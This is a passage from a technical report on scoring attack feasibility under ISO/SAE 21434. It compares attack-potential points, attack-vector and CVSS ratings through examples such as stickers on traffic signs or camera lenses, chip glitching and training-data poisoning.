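| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
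| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

The sum determines the attack feasibility rating:

| Attack feasibility | Sum of points |
|---|---|
| High | 0 to 13 |
| Medium | 14 to 19 |
| Low | 20 to 24 |
| Very low | 25 or more |

Abouelnaga and Jakobs also give EVITA's definitions of the levels. A proficient attacker is familiar with how the system's security behaves, while an expert also knows the algorithms, hardware, tools and attack techniques. An attack needs multiple experts if it draws on several fields. Organisations share restricted information with each other, as a carmaker and its supplier might share a specification. Information at the next level stays inside one organisation, and only a few people know information at the highest level. The attacker already has standard equipment and can get specialised equipment without much effort, but bespoke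 equipment has to be specially made. Breier and Hou class voltage-glitching devices as specialised, though some cost only tens of dollars.

A voltage glitch attack illustrates the arithmetic. The attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to make it skip a security check. In one published case, researchers needed about three days and 300,000 attempts to extract all the software from an instrument cluster. Breier and Hou assume that developing such an attack on one's own unit requires up to a month of work (4 points), an expert (6), public knowledge (0), unlimited access (0) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 14, which gives a medium rating.

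### Where small differences change the rating

The high band is 14 points wide, whereas the medium and low bands are only 6 and 5. EVITA split what is now the high band into two classes, 0 to 9 and 10 to 13. Röttgermann and colleagues call the combined band a "long plateau". An attack can become much harder within this band without any change in its rating.

Elapsed time is the only factor that can take an attack out of the high band by itself. An otherwise trivial attack scores 10 if it requires difficult access and 11 if it depends on strictly confidential information, and in both cases its feasibility is still rated high. This is a weakness of adding points, because low scores on the other factors offset the score for information, even though someone who cannot get the information cannot carry out the attack.

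Around the one-month mark, the scale has the opposite problem. The points for elapsed time rise from 4 for up to a month to 17 for up to six months, a jump wider than the medium and low bands combined. For example, an attack that needs a proficient attacker (3), easy access (1), specialised equipment (4) and only public knowledge (0) scores 8 before elapsed time is added. If the attack takes four weeks, the total is 12 and the feasibility is high, but at six weeks the total is 25 and the feasibility is very low. Engineers can rarely estimate an attack's development time that closely, especially if nobody has developed it yet.

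EVITA gave only 10 points for up to six months, which would put the six-week attack at 18, or medium on the present bands. Röttgermann and colleagues give another time scale, which they attribute to ISO/SAE 21434. It assigns 4 points for up to six months, so the same attack would total 12 and be highly feasible. They cite a table outside Annex G, so these values may come from a draft. An engineer who takes the points from a secondary source should check them against the published annex, because the choice of scale alone can change this attack's feasibility rating from high to very low.

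### One attack with all four ratings

Breier and Hou tested how much the sum depends on assumptions about the attacker. They scored four attacks on the chips in a vehicle's controllers, all without specific countermeasures. They varied whether the attacker had to develop the method or could follow a published procedure, and how much access the attacker had, which sets the window of opportunity. An owner has unlimited access to the car and can buy spare units. A workshop has authorised access for hours or days, which they rate as a moderate window. A third party who would have to remove a controller and put it back unnoticed has a difficult window.

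| Attack | First attacker, own unit | Follower, own unit | Follower, workshop | Follower, third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debugging port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Voltage glitch on an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Recovering a key from a chip's power consumption | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
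| Electromagnetic pulse during a software check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The electromagnetic attack receives all four ratings. The attacker fires a pulse at the chip while it verifies its software, at start-up or during an update, to make the chip accept software it should reject. A first attacker needs up to six months (17 points), an expert (6) and specialised equipment (4). A follower still needs the expert and the equipment but only up to a week, because the remaining work is to find the right position and timing for the pulse on the new target. This reduces the sum from 27 to 11. Worse access can add as many as 10 points, which lowers the follower's rating from high to low. If the damage is major, the attack's risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

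These are not perception attacks. Breier and Hou leave sensor spoofing out of their reference values and write that it needs its own feasibility interpretation. They chose the factor levels themselves, based on published attacks, and have not measured whether other analysts would agree. The result for the electromagnetic pulse is fairly sensitive to one of those choices. If the first attacker needed only a month, the sum would be 14 rather than 27, and the attack would receive three ratings instead of four. Because the scale is the same for any kind of attack, the rating of a perception attack can still shift in the same way if developing it takes months and repeating it takes days.

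Breier and Hou consider the result arbitrary, because neither the state of knowledge nor the attacker's access is a property of the part under analysis. This seems too harsh in one respect. An attack does become easier once someone has published it, and an owner can do things to a car that a passer-by can't, so a method that ignored these differences would be less accurate. But a TARA usually records only one rating per attack path, often without specifying whose effort it describes. Two engineers can therefore rate the same attack "very low" and "high", each correctly for the attacker they had in mind.

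Because elapsed time depends on current expert knowledge, a rating is naturally based on the first attacker's effort while no method is public, and on the follower's effort afterwards. But vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, as Breier and Hou note, and a method may appear at any point in those years. Engineers who rate an unpublished attack for a follower are predicting that a method will be published, while those who rate it for a first attacker have to be ready to revise the rating, possibly from very low to high in a single step.

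### Finding an attack and copying it

Smart-card evaluators have dealt with this problem for years by scoring the two kinds of effort separately. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance for evaluating the chips in bank cards and similar products, calls them identification, the effort to create an attack and demonstrate that it works, and exploitation, the effort to repeat it on another card, for instance "once a script is published on the Internet". Neither the general method in ISO/IEC 18045 nor ISO/SAE 21434 makes this distinction.

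Smart cards have their own table because the state of the art was changing extremely quickly and powerful attacks were "not necessarily 'costly'", according to slides from the evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI. Research on neural networks is in a similar position. The practice has since spread beyond the original smart-card document. ENISA (2025) publishes a version of that document for the European Union's certification scheme, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* uses the same two phases for devices with tamper-resistant enclosures. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) applies the distinction to software for passwordless login. According to the FIDO document, identification generally takes most of the attacker's resources and skill.

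Smart-card evaluators score each factor once for identification and once for exploitation, then add all the scores together because both phases make up the complete attack, according to an earlier edition of the guidance from the Joint Interpretation Library (2020). The follower therefore gets no separate final rating, and the rating bands are higher to account for the combined score. Slides for attack experts from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chip technology, show that a card earns no rating if an attack succeeds with 15 points or fewer and needs at least 31 for the top class. A carmaker who copied the whole procedure would get a single sum, in which months of research could hide how little effort the attack takes to repeat. The useful part for a TARA is scoring the two phases separately, provided the results are kept apart.

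Keeping identification and exploitation separate matters most when anyone can copy the design by printing it. With an adversarial patch, nearly all the skill may go into computing the pattern. If the designer releases the file, someone else can print it and use it on the road without understanding how the neural network works. A research group might take months to develop a patch that a follower could use in an afternoon. Publication also saves a lot of time for someone repeating Breier and Hou's electromagnetic attack, but they must still buy equipment, know how to use it and search for the right settings, so the attack still requires an expert.

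However, a pattern computed for one neural network may fail on another, so the follower benefits only if the published design also works on the target car. If a paper describes the method without releasing the pattern, the follower has more work to do. To repeat a laser attack on a lidar, the follower must still assemble the equipment and hit the sensor. An engineer can account for these differences by checking what a source provides, such as a finished pattern, the code to compute one or only an explanation, and scoring the work the follower still has to do.

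### The disputed window of opportunity

If someone repeating an earlier attack needs little time, skill or equipment, the rating depends mostly on the window of opportunity, the factor whose meaning practitioners dispute most openly.

In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) draw on their first months of using ISO/SAE 21434 at a company that supplies carmakers directly. According to Breier and Hou's summary, Greiner and colleagues found that attack-potential ratings were inconsistent and often did not reflect reality, and that analysts understood the window of opportunity in very different ways. They propose modified scales, more specific interpretations of the standard, and longer lists of examples for its annexes. The evidence comes from one supplier's experience rather than a controlled comparison of analysts, but it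 is still useful because suppliers have to explain their ratings to customers who may have interpreted the same terms differently.

EVITA's definitions show how the confusion can arise, because they combine the length of access with the number of targets the attacker has to reach. An attack scores 1 if it needs up to a day of access and up to ten targets, 4 if it needs up to a month and up to a hundred targets, and 10 beyond that. The definitions don't make clear how to score an attack that needs two months of access to a single target.

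Perception attacks add a further ambiguity, because it isn't obvious what the attacker needs access to. Someone who plans to alter a road sign may buy a second-hand camera unit and experiment on it at home without any time limit, but may need a few minutes unobserved at the sign, which stands in a public street. To harm a particular person, the attacker must also know when that person's car will pass. One analyst might rate the window of opportunity as unlimited based on the camera, another as easy based on the sign, and a third as difficult based on the intended victim. It seems best to rate the most restrictive access that the threat scenario requires. If the scenario is a collision at a junction, any passing car will do, so the rating should not depend on a particular person's habits.

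Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, replace expert judgement of the window of opportunity with a simulation. Their case study simulates a Bluetooth attack by one attacker on one target, in two scenarios on different British motorways. They combine prior information with information from the simulation to estimate the probability that the attack succeeds. A company that wanted to keep the points table would need thresholds to convert this probability into one of the four levels, from unlimited to difficult.

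A simulation of this sort could be useful for attacks that depend on a brief encounter. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in about 7 seconds, and a model of traffic and lines of sight could estimate how much of that time a roadside attacker would have to hit its lidar. The simulation is less suited to sticker attacks, because the attacker can put the sticker up on a quiet night and leave it there. The length of each encounter then matters less than how soon someone notices the sticker and removes it, and a motorway simulation would need to model road maintenance to estimate that.

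Breier and Hou report that Kamtam and colleagues also criticize the window-of-opportunity factor for not separating remote attacks from physical ones. An owner with a car in the garage scores 0, and so does a remote attacker with unlimited network access. The factor measures how difficult access is, and physical access is sometimes easy. Anyone can walk up to a sign, for example, so an automatic penalty for physical contact would make the rating less accurate in that case. The criticism is reasonable if the factor is supposed to reflect how many vehicles an attacker can reach.

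### The case for keeping the method

Engineers use the method despite these problems. In October 2026, for example, Marques and colleagues rated the attack paths in the headlamp system by both attack vector and attack potential. Breier and Hou showed how widely the method's results can vary, but they still recommend it over the other two methods for hardware attacks that need closer examination.

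The main argument for the attack-potential rating is that it can distinguish easy physical attacks from hard ones. Physical access affects the sum mainly through the window of opportunity, which contributes at most 10 of the 25 points required for a very low feasibility rating. The remaining points have to come from other obstacles, such as months of work or custom-built equipment.

The five separate scores also give others a record they can check and update, which a single rating of "low" does not. If two engineers disagree about an attack, they can compare their scores and may find that they differ on only one. If a researcher publishes a method for the attack, an engineer can change the scores for time and expertise and leave the rest alone.

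A serious objection to adding the scores is that no single value can express the attacker's effort. Schröder and Breier reached this conclusion in 2024 work, cited by Breier and Hou, in which they used separate indicators for damage and effort to measure attacks on machine-learning models in automated driving. The standard nevertheless requires one of four ratings, so any conforming method must eventually reduce the effort to a single level. Engineers can at least keep the individual scores next to the result, so readers can see whether 14 points came from long research or from scarce equipment.

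Removing elapsed time, the most volatile factor, to simplify the method would be a mistake for perception attacks. HEAVENS, the older risk model, omits it on the grounds that it is not a "first-order parameter". Röttgermann and colleagues share that concern, and to make HEAVENS comparable with the standard they calculate elapsed time as half the sum of the other four factors. This suits attacks that take longer because they require more skill, information, access or equipment. But a research group may need months to compute a pattern with public information and ordinary computers. The formula would give this attack a low score for time because its scores for knowledge and equipment are low.

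A better remedy is to keep all five factors and record who the attacker is, what is already public and which object the attacker has to reach. Röttgermann and colleagues rightly caution that no numerical scheme can remove the variation between experts' estimates. Stating who the attacker is would not remove it either, but it would stop two engineers from giving different ratings just because one was scoring the attack's inventor and the other someone repeating it with a printer.

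## How the attack-vector and CVSS ratings treat a physical attack

An engineer who finds the attack-potential points too open to argument can use one of the two simpler methods in Annex G, the attack vector alone or the exploitability part of CVSS. Neither requires guessing how many months an attack takes to develop. But both rate the feasibility of every attack that requires physical access as very low, and neither has an obvious category for a sticker on a road sign.

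### Rating an attack by its route

The attack-vector method is a short lookup table:

| Attack vector | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| Network | High |
| Adjacent | Medium |
| Local | Low |
| Physical | Very low |

A network attack can come from anywhere on the internet, and an adjacent attack from within range of a connection such as Bluetooth. In a local attack, the attacker uses access to the system itself, for instance by logging in or getting someone to open a harmful file. In a physical attack, the attacker touches the target. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the rating depends on the logical and physical distance between the attacker and the item: "the more remote, the higher rating". Skill, equipment and preparation time do not affect it.

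The rating should measure how difficult an attack is, and distance is only a proxy for that. Attacks from a distance are often easier, since sending a message to a car is easier than breaking into a garage.

The attack-potential and attack-vector methods rank the same two attacks in opposite orders in an example from Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci's *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*. The item is an electric window with a force sensor that stops the glass when it meets a hand. An attacker can disable the sensor through the car's network connection or by plugging into the diagnostic socket. On their own simplified attack-potential scale, Costantino and colleagues rate the feasibility of the network attack low and that of the socket attack medium, because disabling a sensor through the socket is relatively simple. The attack-vector method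 rates the socket attack very low, and the network attack high if the connection reaches the internet.

The method's simplicity has some value because two engineers who agree on the attack vector always reach the same rating, and they can do so before anyone has chosen the chips.

### The CVSS formula

FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security incident response teams, owns CVSS. The full score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage follows. A TARA rates damage separately, so Annex G borrows only the exploitability part. It uses CVSS version 3.1, according to Röttgermann and colleagues, and the formula is

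*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* stands for the attack vector. *C* is attack complexity, which is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. *P* reflects the privileges, or access rights, that the attacker needs on the system beforehand. *U* is user interaction, meaning whether someone other than the attacker has to do something. FIRST gives these weights:

| Metric | Weights |
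|---|---|
| Attack vector (*V*) | Network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (*C*) | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (*P*) | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (*U*) | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

(Abouelnaga and Jakobs print 0.75 as the highest vector weight, which is probably a slip.)

*E* can range from 0.12 to 3.89. Breier and Hou give the upper limit for a very low feasibility rating as 1.05, which is about a quarter of the way up that range. Dividing the range into equal quarters puts the upper limit for low at about 2.0 and for medium at about 2.95.

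To set the weights, FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into groups by how severe its members judged them to be. It then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the complete scores, which include damage, matched those groups. The weight of 0.20 for a physical vector therefore helps to reproduce opinions about the severity of mostly software flaws, and does not measure how hard it is to get physical access to a component. The group also accepted errors of up to 0.5 points, which is small on a ten-point scale but more than half the width of a feasibility band.

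CVSS also rates a different attacker than attack potential does. The analyst assumes that the attacker has already found the weakness and knows the target well, so the months spent finding the weakness do not count. This attacker is more like someone repeating a known attack than the first person to carry it out. Preparation can still make the attack complexity high, but that metric has only two values, so a week and a year of preparation may get the same rating. CVSS has a separate metric for whether working attack code is available, but the formula for *E* leaves it out. If someone publishes a method, *E* rises only if the engineer decides that the attack is no longer complex.

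### Why a physical attack cannot rise above very low

Breier and Hou show that the formula has a ceiling for physical attacks. The easiest imaginable attack has low complexity, needs no privileges and needs no help from a user. The product of those three weights is 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.556. With a physical vector,

*E* ≤ 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91

This is below the 1.05 limit, so the feasibility is very low. Anything that makes the attack harder lowers *E* further. A typical laboratory attack on a chip, with high complexity, scores 0.52 and is also rated very low. The vector weight would have to be about 0.23 for even the easiest physical attack to get a higher rating. CVSS uses higher privilege weights when a flaw affects systems beyond the one attacked, but this doesn't raise the maximum *E* for a physical attack because the weight for "none" stays at 0.85.

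Because of this ceiling, very different targets can get the same rating. Breier and Hou compare a key shared by a whole fleet of cars, which an attacker can read through an open debugging port, with a key inside a security chip that has passed an independent evaluation. Attack feasibility is rated very low for both. Under the attack-potential method, however, reading memory through an open port was highly feasible for every attacker they considered.

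If a supplier closes the port, the car is safer, but the rating stays the same because it was already the lowest possible. The rating therefore gives engineers no reason to ask for the change. The standard's example for setting assurance levels, which determine how rigorous the security work must be, also uses the attack vector, so the same problem can affect testing.

Switching methods midway through an analysis is risky. According to Costantino and colleagues, Powley and colleagues compared the three methods using a draft of the standard and found that they were not equivalent or interchangeable. A company that rates remote attacks by attack vector and physical ones by attack potential could not safely compare "medium" ratings across the two methods.

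### Which vector describes a sticker on a sign

In the stop sign example, the attacker sticks a printed pattern on the sign, and a passing car's camera system classifies it as a speed limit sign. The privileges required are easy to score because the attacker needs no account on the car, but the attack vector is much harder to score because none of its four CVSS definitions describes the attack well.

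An attack is physical if the attacker has to "physically touch or manipulate the vulnerable component". FIRST's examples include stealing encryption keys from a computer's memory after gaining access to the machine. Here the vulnerable component is the camera or its classifier, and the attacker touches neither. The sign cannot be the vulnerable component because it lies outside the item. If the sticker counted as "manipulating" the camera because it changes what the camera records, every successful attack would count as physical, since each one manipulates its target in that sense.

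Engineers may still choose "physical" because sticking something to a metal plate is a physical act, and because researchers often call printed patterns "physical" attacks to distinguish them from altered image files. Researchers use the word this way whether or not the attacker touches the car.

The local vector covers components that are not "bound to the network stack", which is true of a camera's view of the road. It also requires the attacker to act through "read/write/execute capabilities", which someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign does not have on the car. However, the category also includes attacks that depend on another person's action. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) gives the example of tricking someone into opening a malicious document. A sticker attack is quite similar, because the attacker prepares harmful content and leaves it where the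 target will come across it, without ever connecting to the target. The comparison is weaker in that the driver makes no choice equivalent to opening the document.

An adjacent attack has to target a component on a network and be "limited at the protocol level to a logically adjacent topology". A sticker on a sign uses no protocol, so it doesn't meet this definition. The argument for rating it adjacent is based on distance. A Bluetooth attacker has to be within radio range of the car, and a sign has to be within the camera's view. If the scale ranks attacks by distance, a sticker belongs somewhere in the middle.

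The distance between attacker and car is hard to measure, though, because the car may be nowhere near when the attacker puts up the sticker, and the attacker may be in another city by the time the car reads the sign. The attacker can therefore be as remote as someone on the internet, but the network vector requires a network connection, so the definitions don't support a rating of high.

The local rating best fits the wording, adjacent best fits the idea of distance, and physical fits only the everyday meaning of the word. None is clearly correct, so an engineer who chooses one should write down why.

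For *A Hybrid Human-AI Model for Enhanced Automated Vulnerability Scoring* (2025), ten automotive security analysts used CVSS to score 15 types of attack, mostly on vehicle sensors. In the questionnaire's options for how close the attacker must be, "physical" required direct contact and "adjacent" required the same local network. No option described an attacker who shines a light or alters an object in the scene, so the analysts had to fit such attacks into categories meant for other kinds of attack.

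The questionnaire also listed a USB port as an example of local access, whereas FIRST lists some USB attacks as physical. The boundary between local and physical access, where the ceiling applies, is therefore uncertain even for attacks that use a plug.

### How far the choice moves the rating

The table shows the same sticker under the three readings, assuming the attacker needs no privileges and using the limits of 1.05, 2.0 and 2.95.

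| Sticker read as | Attack-vector rating | *E* in the easiest case | *E* with high complexity | *E* with high complexity and user interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Very low | 0.91, very low | 0.52, very low | 0.38, very low |
| Local | Low | 2.52, medium | 1.44, low | 1.05, very low |
| Adjacent | Medium | 2.84, medium | 1.62, low | 1.18, low |

Rating the sticker as local instead of physical multiplies *E* by 2.75, while complexity and user interaction together can change it by a factor of at most 2.4. Local and adjacent differ much less, with weights of 0.55 and 0.62. In the easiest case, CVSS rates both as medium, whereas the attack-vector method rates them a full level apart. An engineer using CVSS can therefore tolerate some doubt about whether a sticker is local or adjacent, but needs to be sure whether it is physical.

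The remaining metrics are also uncertain. Attack complexity is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success. Rain, glare and the angle of approach are outside the attacker's control, which suggests high complexity, but a pattern that has worked on a hundred test drives in mixed weather would be a good reason to choose low. Engineers can settle the complexity rating by testing, unlike the attack-vector rating.

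The user interaction rating can depend on whether a human is driving. A car has to drive past the sign, so an engineer could say that the attack requires the driver's participation. With low complexity, a sticker attack rated as local then scores 1.83, or low. If the same car later drives without a human, nobody has to participate, and the score rises to 2.52, or medium, even though the attacker's work is the same. It seems more sensible to treat passing the sign as ordinary operation of the car and score user interaction as "none".

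A map that shows the stop sign, and so contradicts the camera, does not lower *E* either. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, the analyst must assume under CVSS that the component is in that configuration. The engineer has to account for the map elsewhere in the TARA, for example by defining separate attack paths for cars with and without a map.

### A sticker on the lens

A sticker on the camera lens is much easier to classify. The attacker has to touch the camera, which is part of the item, so the vector is physical and both methods rate the attack's feasibility very low. *E* cannot exceed 0.91, even if the attacker needs only a cheap translucent sticker and a minute beside a parked car.

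Many forward-facing cameras sit behind the windscreen, and an attacker can put the sticker on the outside of the glass, touching the car but not the camera. If the item description includes only the camera and its software, a strict reader could say that the attack is not physical, and the ceiling would no longer apply. Including the piece of windscreen in front of the lens in the item avoids this, and is reasonable because the camera needs a clear view through it to work properly.

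A sticker on a sign and a sticker on a camera lens may cost the same and require equally little skill, yet the first attack's feasibility can be rated medium and the second's very low. Some difference is justifiable, because an attacker has to reach each car separately to alter its lens, whereas an altered sign affects every vulnerable car that passes. But putting a sticker on a lens is not difficult, and a "very low" rating should mean that an attack takes very high effort.

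The comparison also shows that a clearer definition would solve only part of the problem. Even if FIRST or the standard's editors classified a sticker on a sign as adjacent, a sticker on the lens would still be rated very low, because it is already classified correctly and the weights cap its rating at that level.

### Why the scale rewards distance

FIRST explains the scale by the number of people who could carry out an attack. It assumes that more people can exploit a flaw over a network than can physically access a device, so it scores the network flaw higher. This assumption is reasonable for a server in a locked room, since millions of people can send it a message but only a few employees can touch it. An attacker who finds a flaw can also try it remotely on one server after another without travelling.

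The assumption depends on barriers such as walls, locks and staff who notice strangers. A car's camera has no such barrier in front of it. It is meant to take in whatever is in view, including objects its manufacturer has never inspected, and let the car act on them. Anyone who can stand beside a public road can put something in its view. There are fewer potential attackers than internet users, but far more than people with a key to the car.

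An attacker doesn't always need a network to repeat an attack either, since traffic brings new cars to an altered sign. A sticker still isn't equivalent to a network attack, which might reach cars in several countries within an hour. Remote attacks arguably deserve more attention because they scale so well, but the number of cars an attacker can harm is little indication of how hard it is to harm one.

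The attack-vector method can also rate feasibility too high. A remote attack that has to get past authentication, a gateway and signed software is rated high solely because it begins on a network. Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *PSP Framework*, question more generally whether feasibility models from information technology suit vehicles. The borrowed scale is reasonable for connected parts of the car, such as its mobile data link, but much less suited to sensors, whose inputs do not arrive over a network.

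The attack-vector method makes the distinction between remote and physical attacks that Kamtam and colleagues found lacking in the attack-potential method, but it considers nothing else. An engineer who wants to know both how hard an attack is and how many cars it can reach would do better to rate the two separately.

### What CVSS 4.0 changed

CVSS 4.0 came out in November 2023, more than two years after ISO/SAE 21434, and keeps the four attack vectors and almost all of their wording. A physical attack still involves touching or manipulating the vulnerable system. The adjacent definition now refers to a "protocol stack" instead of a network stack, and to "shared proximity", with Bluetooth and near-field communication as examples. Even with shared proximity, an adjacent attack must work through a protocol, so a sticker on a sign still fits none of the four vectors.

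Some of the other changes suit perception attacks better. Attack complexity now covers only the work of getting around security measures. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally from how and where the system operates. If a sticker fails in heavy rain but the classifier has no defence against it, an engineer could score the attack complexity as low and record the weather as an attack requirement. Version 3.1 would combine the two in one metric.

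User interaction now has a passive level for people who take part unintentionally. One of FIRST's examples is a visitor to a website that has been altered to display malicious content. A driver who passes an altered sign is in a similar position. An optional "automatable" metric records whether an attacker can reliably automate an attack across many targets. This separates repetition from distance, but it doesn't affect the score. A sticker would probably not qualify as automatable, because someone has to put it up by hand.

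The developers replaced the formula for *E*. They grouped about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets by severity, and put the sets in order. The new score comes from a lookup table, with small adjustments for differences within each set. It takes the damage into account, and there is no separate exploitability number to compare with the 1.05 limit. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes this as "a different methodology for determining severity".

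Physical attacks are still at a disadvantage. One of the groupings combines the attack vector, privileges and user interaction into three levels, and a physical vector always falls into the lowest. A sticker attack rated as local or adjacent reaches the middle level if the attacker needs no privileges. Whether the attacker touches the target therefore matters as much as before, although other groupings also affect the final score.

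A carmaker that uses CVSS for feasibility has to stay with version 3.1 or devise its own way to convert version 4.0 metrics into a rating. It should check the source of any formula it uses. *A Hybrid Human-AI Model for Enhanced Automated Vulnerability Scoring* gives a product formula for version 4.0 that is not part of FIRST's scoring method. The formula uses a weight of 0.29 for a physical vector instead of 0.20, and with its weights the easiest physical attack scores 1.33. An engineer who compared that score with the old limit of 1.05 would rate a sticker on a lens as low instead of very low, only because the weights had changed.

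## Rating stickers, patches and projected images aimed at cameras

A sticker on a stop sign fits none of the four attack vectors, but an engineer can score it on every attack-potential factor. The rating depends mainly on whether the attacker has to compute the pattern or only print it, and on whether a pattern that fools one neural network also fools the network in the target car. Researchers have tested such patterns on production cars since 2019, and the results have varied widely.

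### The same patch for two attackers

The table rates an attack that uses a printed patch to make passing cars misread a stop sign. It covers three attackers: one who develops the patch using only public knowledge, one who develops it using confidential details of the car's classifier, and one who reuses a finished pattern that works on this car. The levels are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment.

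| Factor | First attacker, public knowledge | First attacker, confidential knowledge | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 1 day: 0 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
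| Sum and rating | 24, low | 31, very low | 1, high |

Six months is enough to collect images, compute patterns and test prints outdoors. The work requires an expert in neural networks but only an ordinary computer and printer. Access to the sign is easy. A later attacker who copies the pattern needs no knowledge of the classifier, even if its design is confidential, because the first attacker already used that knowledge to make the pattern.

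Other levels are just as defensible for the first attacker. Someone who finishes within a month scores 4 points for time instead of 17, which lowers the sums in the first two columns to 11 (high) and 18 (medium). The patch can therefore receive any of the four ratings even when the scale is used correctly. The original sum in the first column, 24, is also at the top of the low band, so if access to the sign is moderate instead of easy, the sum rises to 27 and the rating falls to very low.

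Confidential knowledge adds 7 points but makes the pattern easier to compute, since the attacker can check each change against the real network. If it shortens the work from six months to one, the attack scores 18, compared with 24 for an attacker with public knowledge who needs six months. Both attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, so the engineer would use the higher feasibility rating, medium.

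The follower's rating is much more stable. A follower who needs a week (1), some familiarity with the subject (3) and moderate access (4) scores 8. If access is difficult rather than moderate, perhaps because a surveillance camera covers the junction, the sum rises to 14, which is medium.

Many attackers who copy published work have only a paper that describes the method. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks on signs from the papers, with advice from the original authors, because none of the original groups had released its code. The rebuilt attacks achieved success rates of 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent on research models, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent in the original papers. An attacker doing this needs to be an expert (6) and may need a month (4), which gives 11 points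 with easy access (1). The attack's feasibility is still high, but it would drop to low if the rebuilding took six weeks.

### Ghosh's scores for a camera

Ghosh publishes scores for five attack paths against a camera-based object classifier. The last column applies the standard's bands to each sum.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Published rating | Rating by the bands |
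|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the lens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | High | High |
| Remote attack on the camera's automatic controls | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | High | Medium |
| Lens flare or ghost images, from a distance | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 34 | Medium | Very low |
| Physical access to the car's network or a controller | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 27 | Very low | Very low |
| Malware | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Medium | Medium |

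Ghosh states the bands correctly in the text, but two of the five ratings contradict them. The error in the remote attack's rating does not affect the result, because a sticker on the lens leads to the same threat and the analysis uses the sticker's high rating.

The lens-flare error affects the risk value because lens flare is the only attack path listed for its threat. Ghosh carries the medium rating forward and obtains a risk value of 4 for severe damage, whereas a very low rating would give 1. The threat then appears among those that need treatment. However, the medium rating may be reasonable and the scores too high, since six months and custom-built equipment seem a lot for shining a light into a lens. With up to a month (4) and specialised equipment (4), the sum would be 18, which is medium.

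The score of 4 for a lens sticker comes entirely from the window of opportunity. It fits an attacker who simply covers the lens or copies a finished design. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a more sophisticated, hard-to-notice sticker with a pattern of dots that fools a classifier without anyone touching the objects in view. Designing one takes an expert (6) and perhaps a month (4). Adding 4 points for Ghosh's moderate access gives 14, or medium.

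Ghosh's scores for objects in the scene also vary. Tape on a traffic sign scores 0 because it gets the lowest level on every factor. In a later case study, a patch on the back of a truck scores 7 on the five standard factors, and printed posters that attack speed-limit recognition score 14. These sums exclude a sixth factor that Ghosh adds for the robustness of the neural network. Attack feasibility would be rated high for the tape and the patch, and medium for the posters. Like Ghosh's impact ratings, these values are examples, more useful for showing how the method works than as reference ratings for a particular car.

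### Ratings by judgement

Pavlitska and colleagues assign feasibility levels directly instead of calculating them from points, and explain each level in a few words. They rate a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as medium because the attacker "needs physical proximity". They also rate a crafted object placed in the scene as medium, because of "physical access". They rate poisoning training data with manipulated images as high because they consider injection easy.

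| Attack | Published rating | Rating by attack vector alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the lens | High (Ghosh) | Very low |
| Tape on a road sign | High, from a sum of 0 (Ghosh) | Very low if read as physical, low if local, medium if adjacent |
| Sticker on another vehicle | Medium (Pavlitska and colleagues) | As for the road sign |
| Manipulated training images | High (Pavlitska and colleagues) | High if the attacker uploads them over the internet |

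The lens sticker's feasibility rating changes from high to very low, the two ends of the scale, when the engineer changes method. Pavlitska and colleagues come closer to the attack-vector method, since they count the need to be nearby as an obstacle and rate an upload as easier. But unlike that method, they do not treat physical access as nearly prohibitive.

The high feasibility rating for data poisoning is questionable. It may be right for a manufacturer that trains on images anyone can contribute. If the manufacturer uses only its own recordings, the attacker might need a month (4), an expert (6), confidential knowledge of the training process (7) and difficult access (10). These add up to 27 points, which is a very low feasibility rating. The rating therefore depends on where the training data comes from, which an engineer can find out.

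Pavlitska and colleagues give some other reasons that would not count in an attack-potential rating. They rate an object with an unrealistic shape as low because the system could detect it "if monitored", but detection by the car is a defence and does not reduce the attacker's work. They suggest checking the levels with several experts or against data from real incidents.

### What the early experiments required

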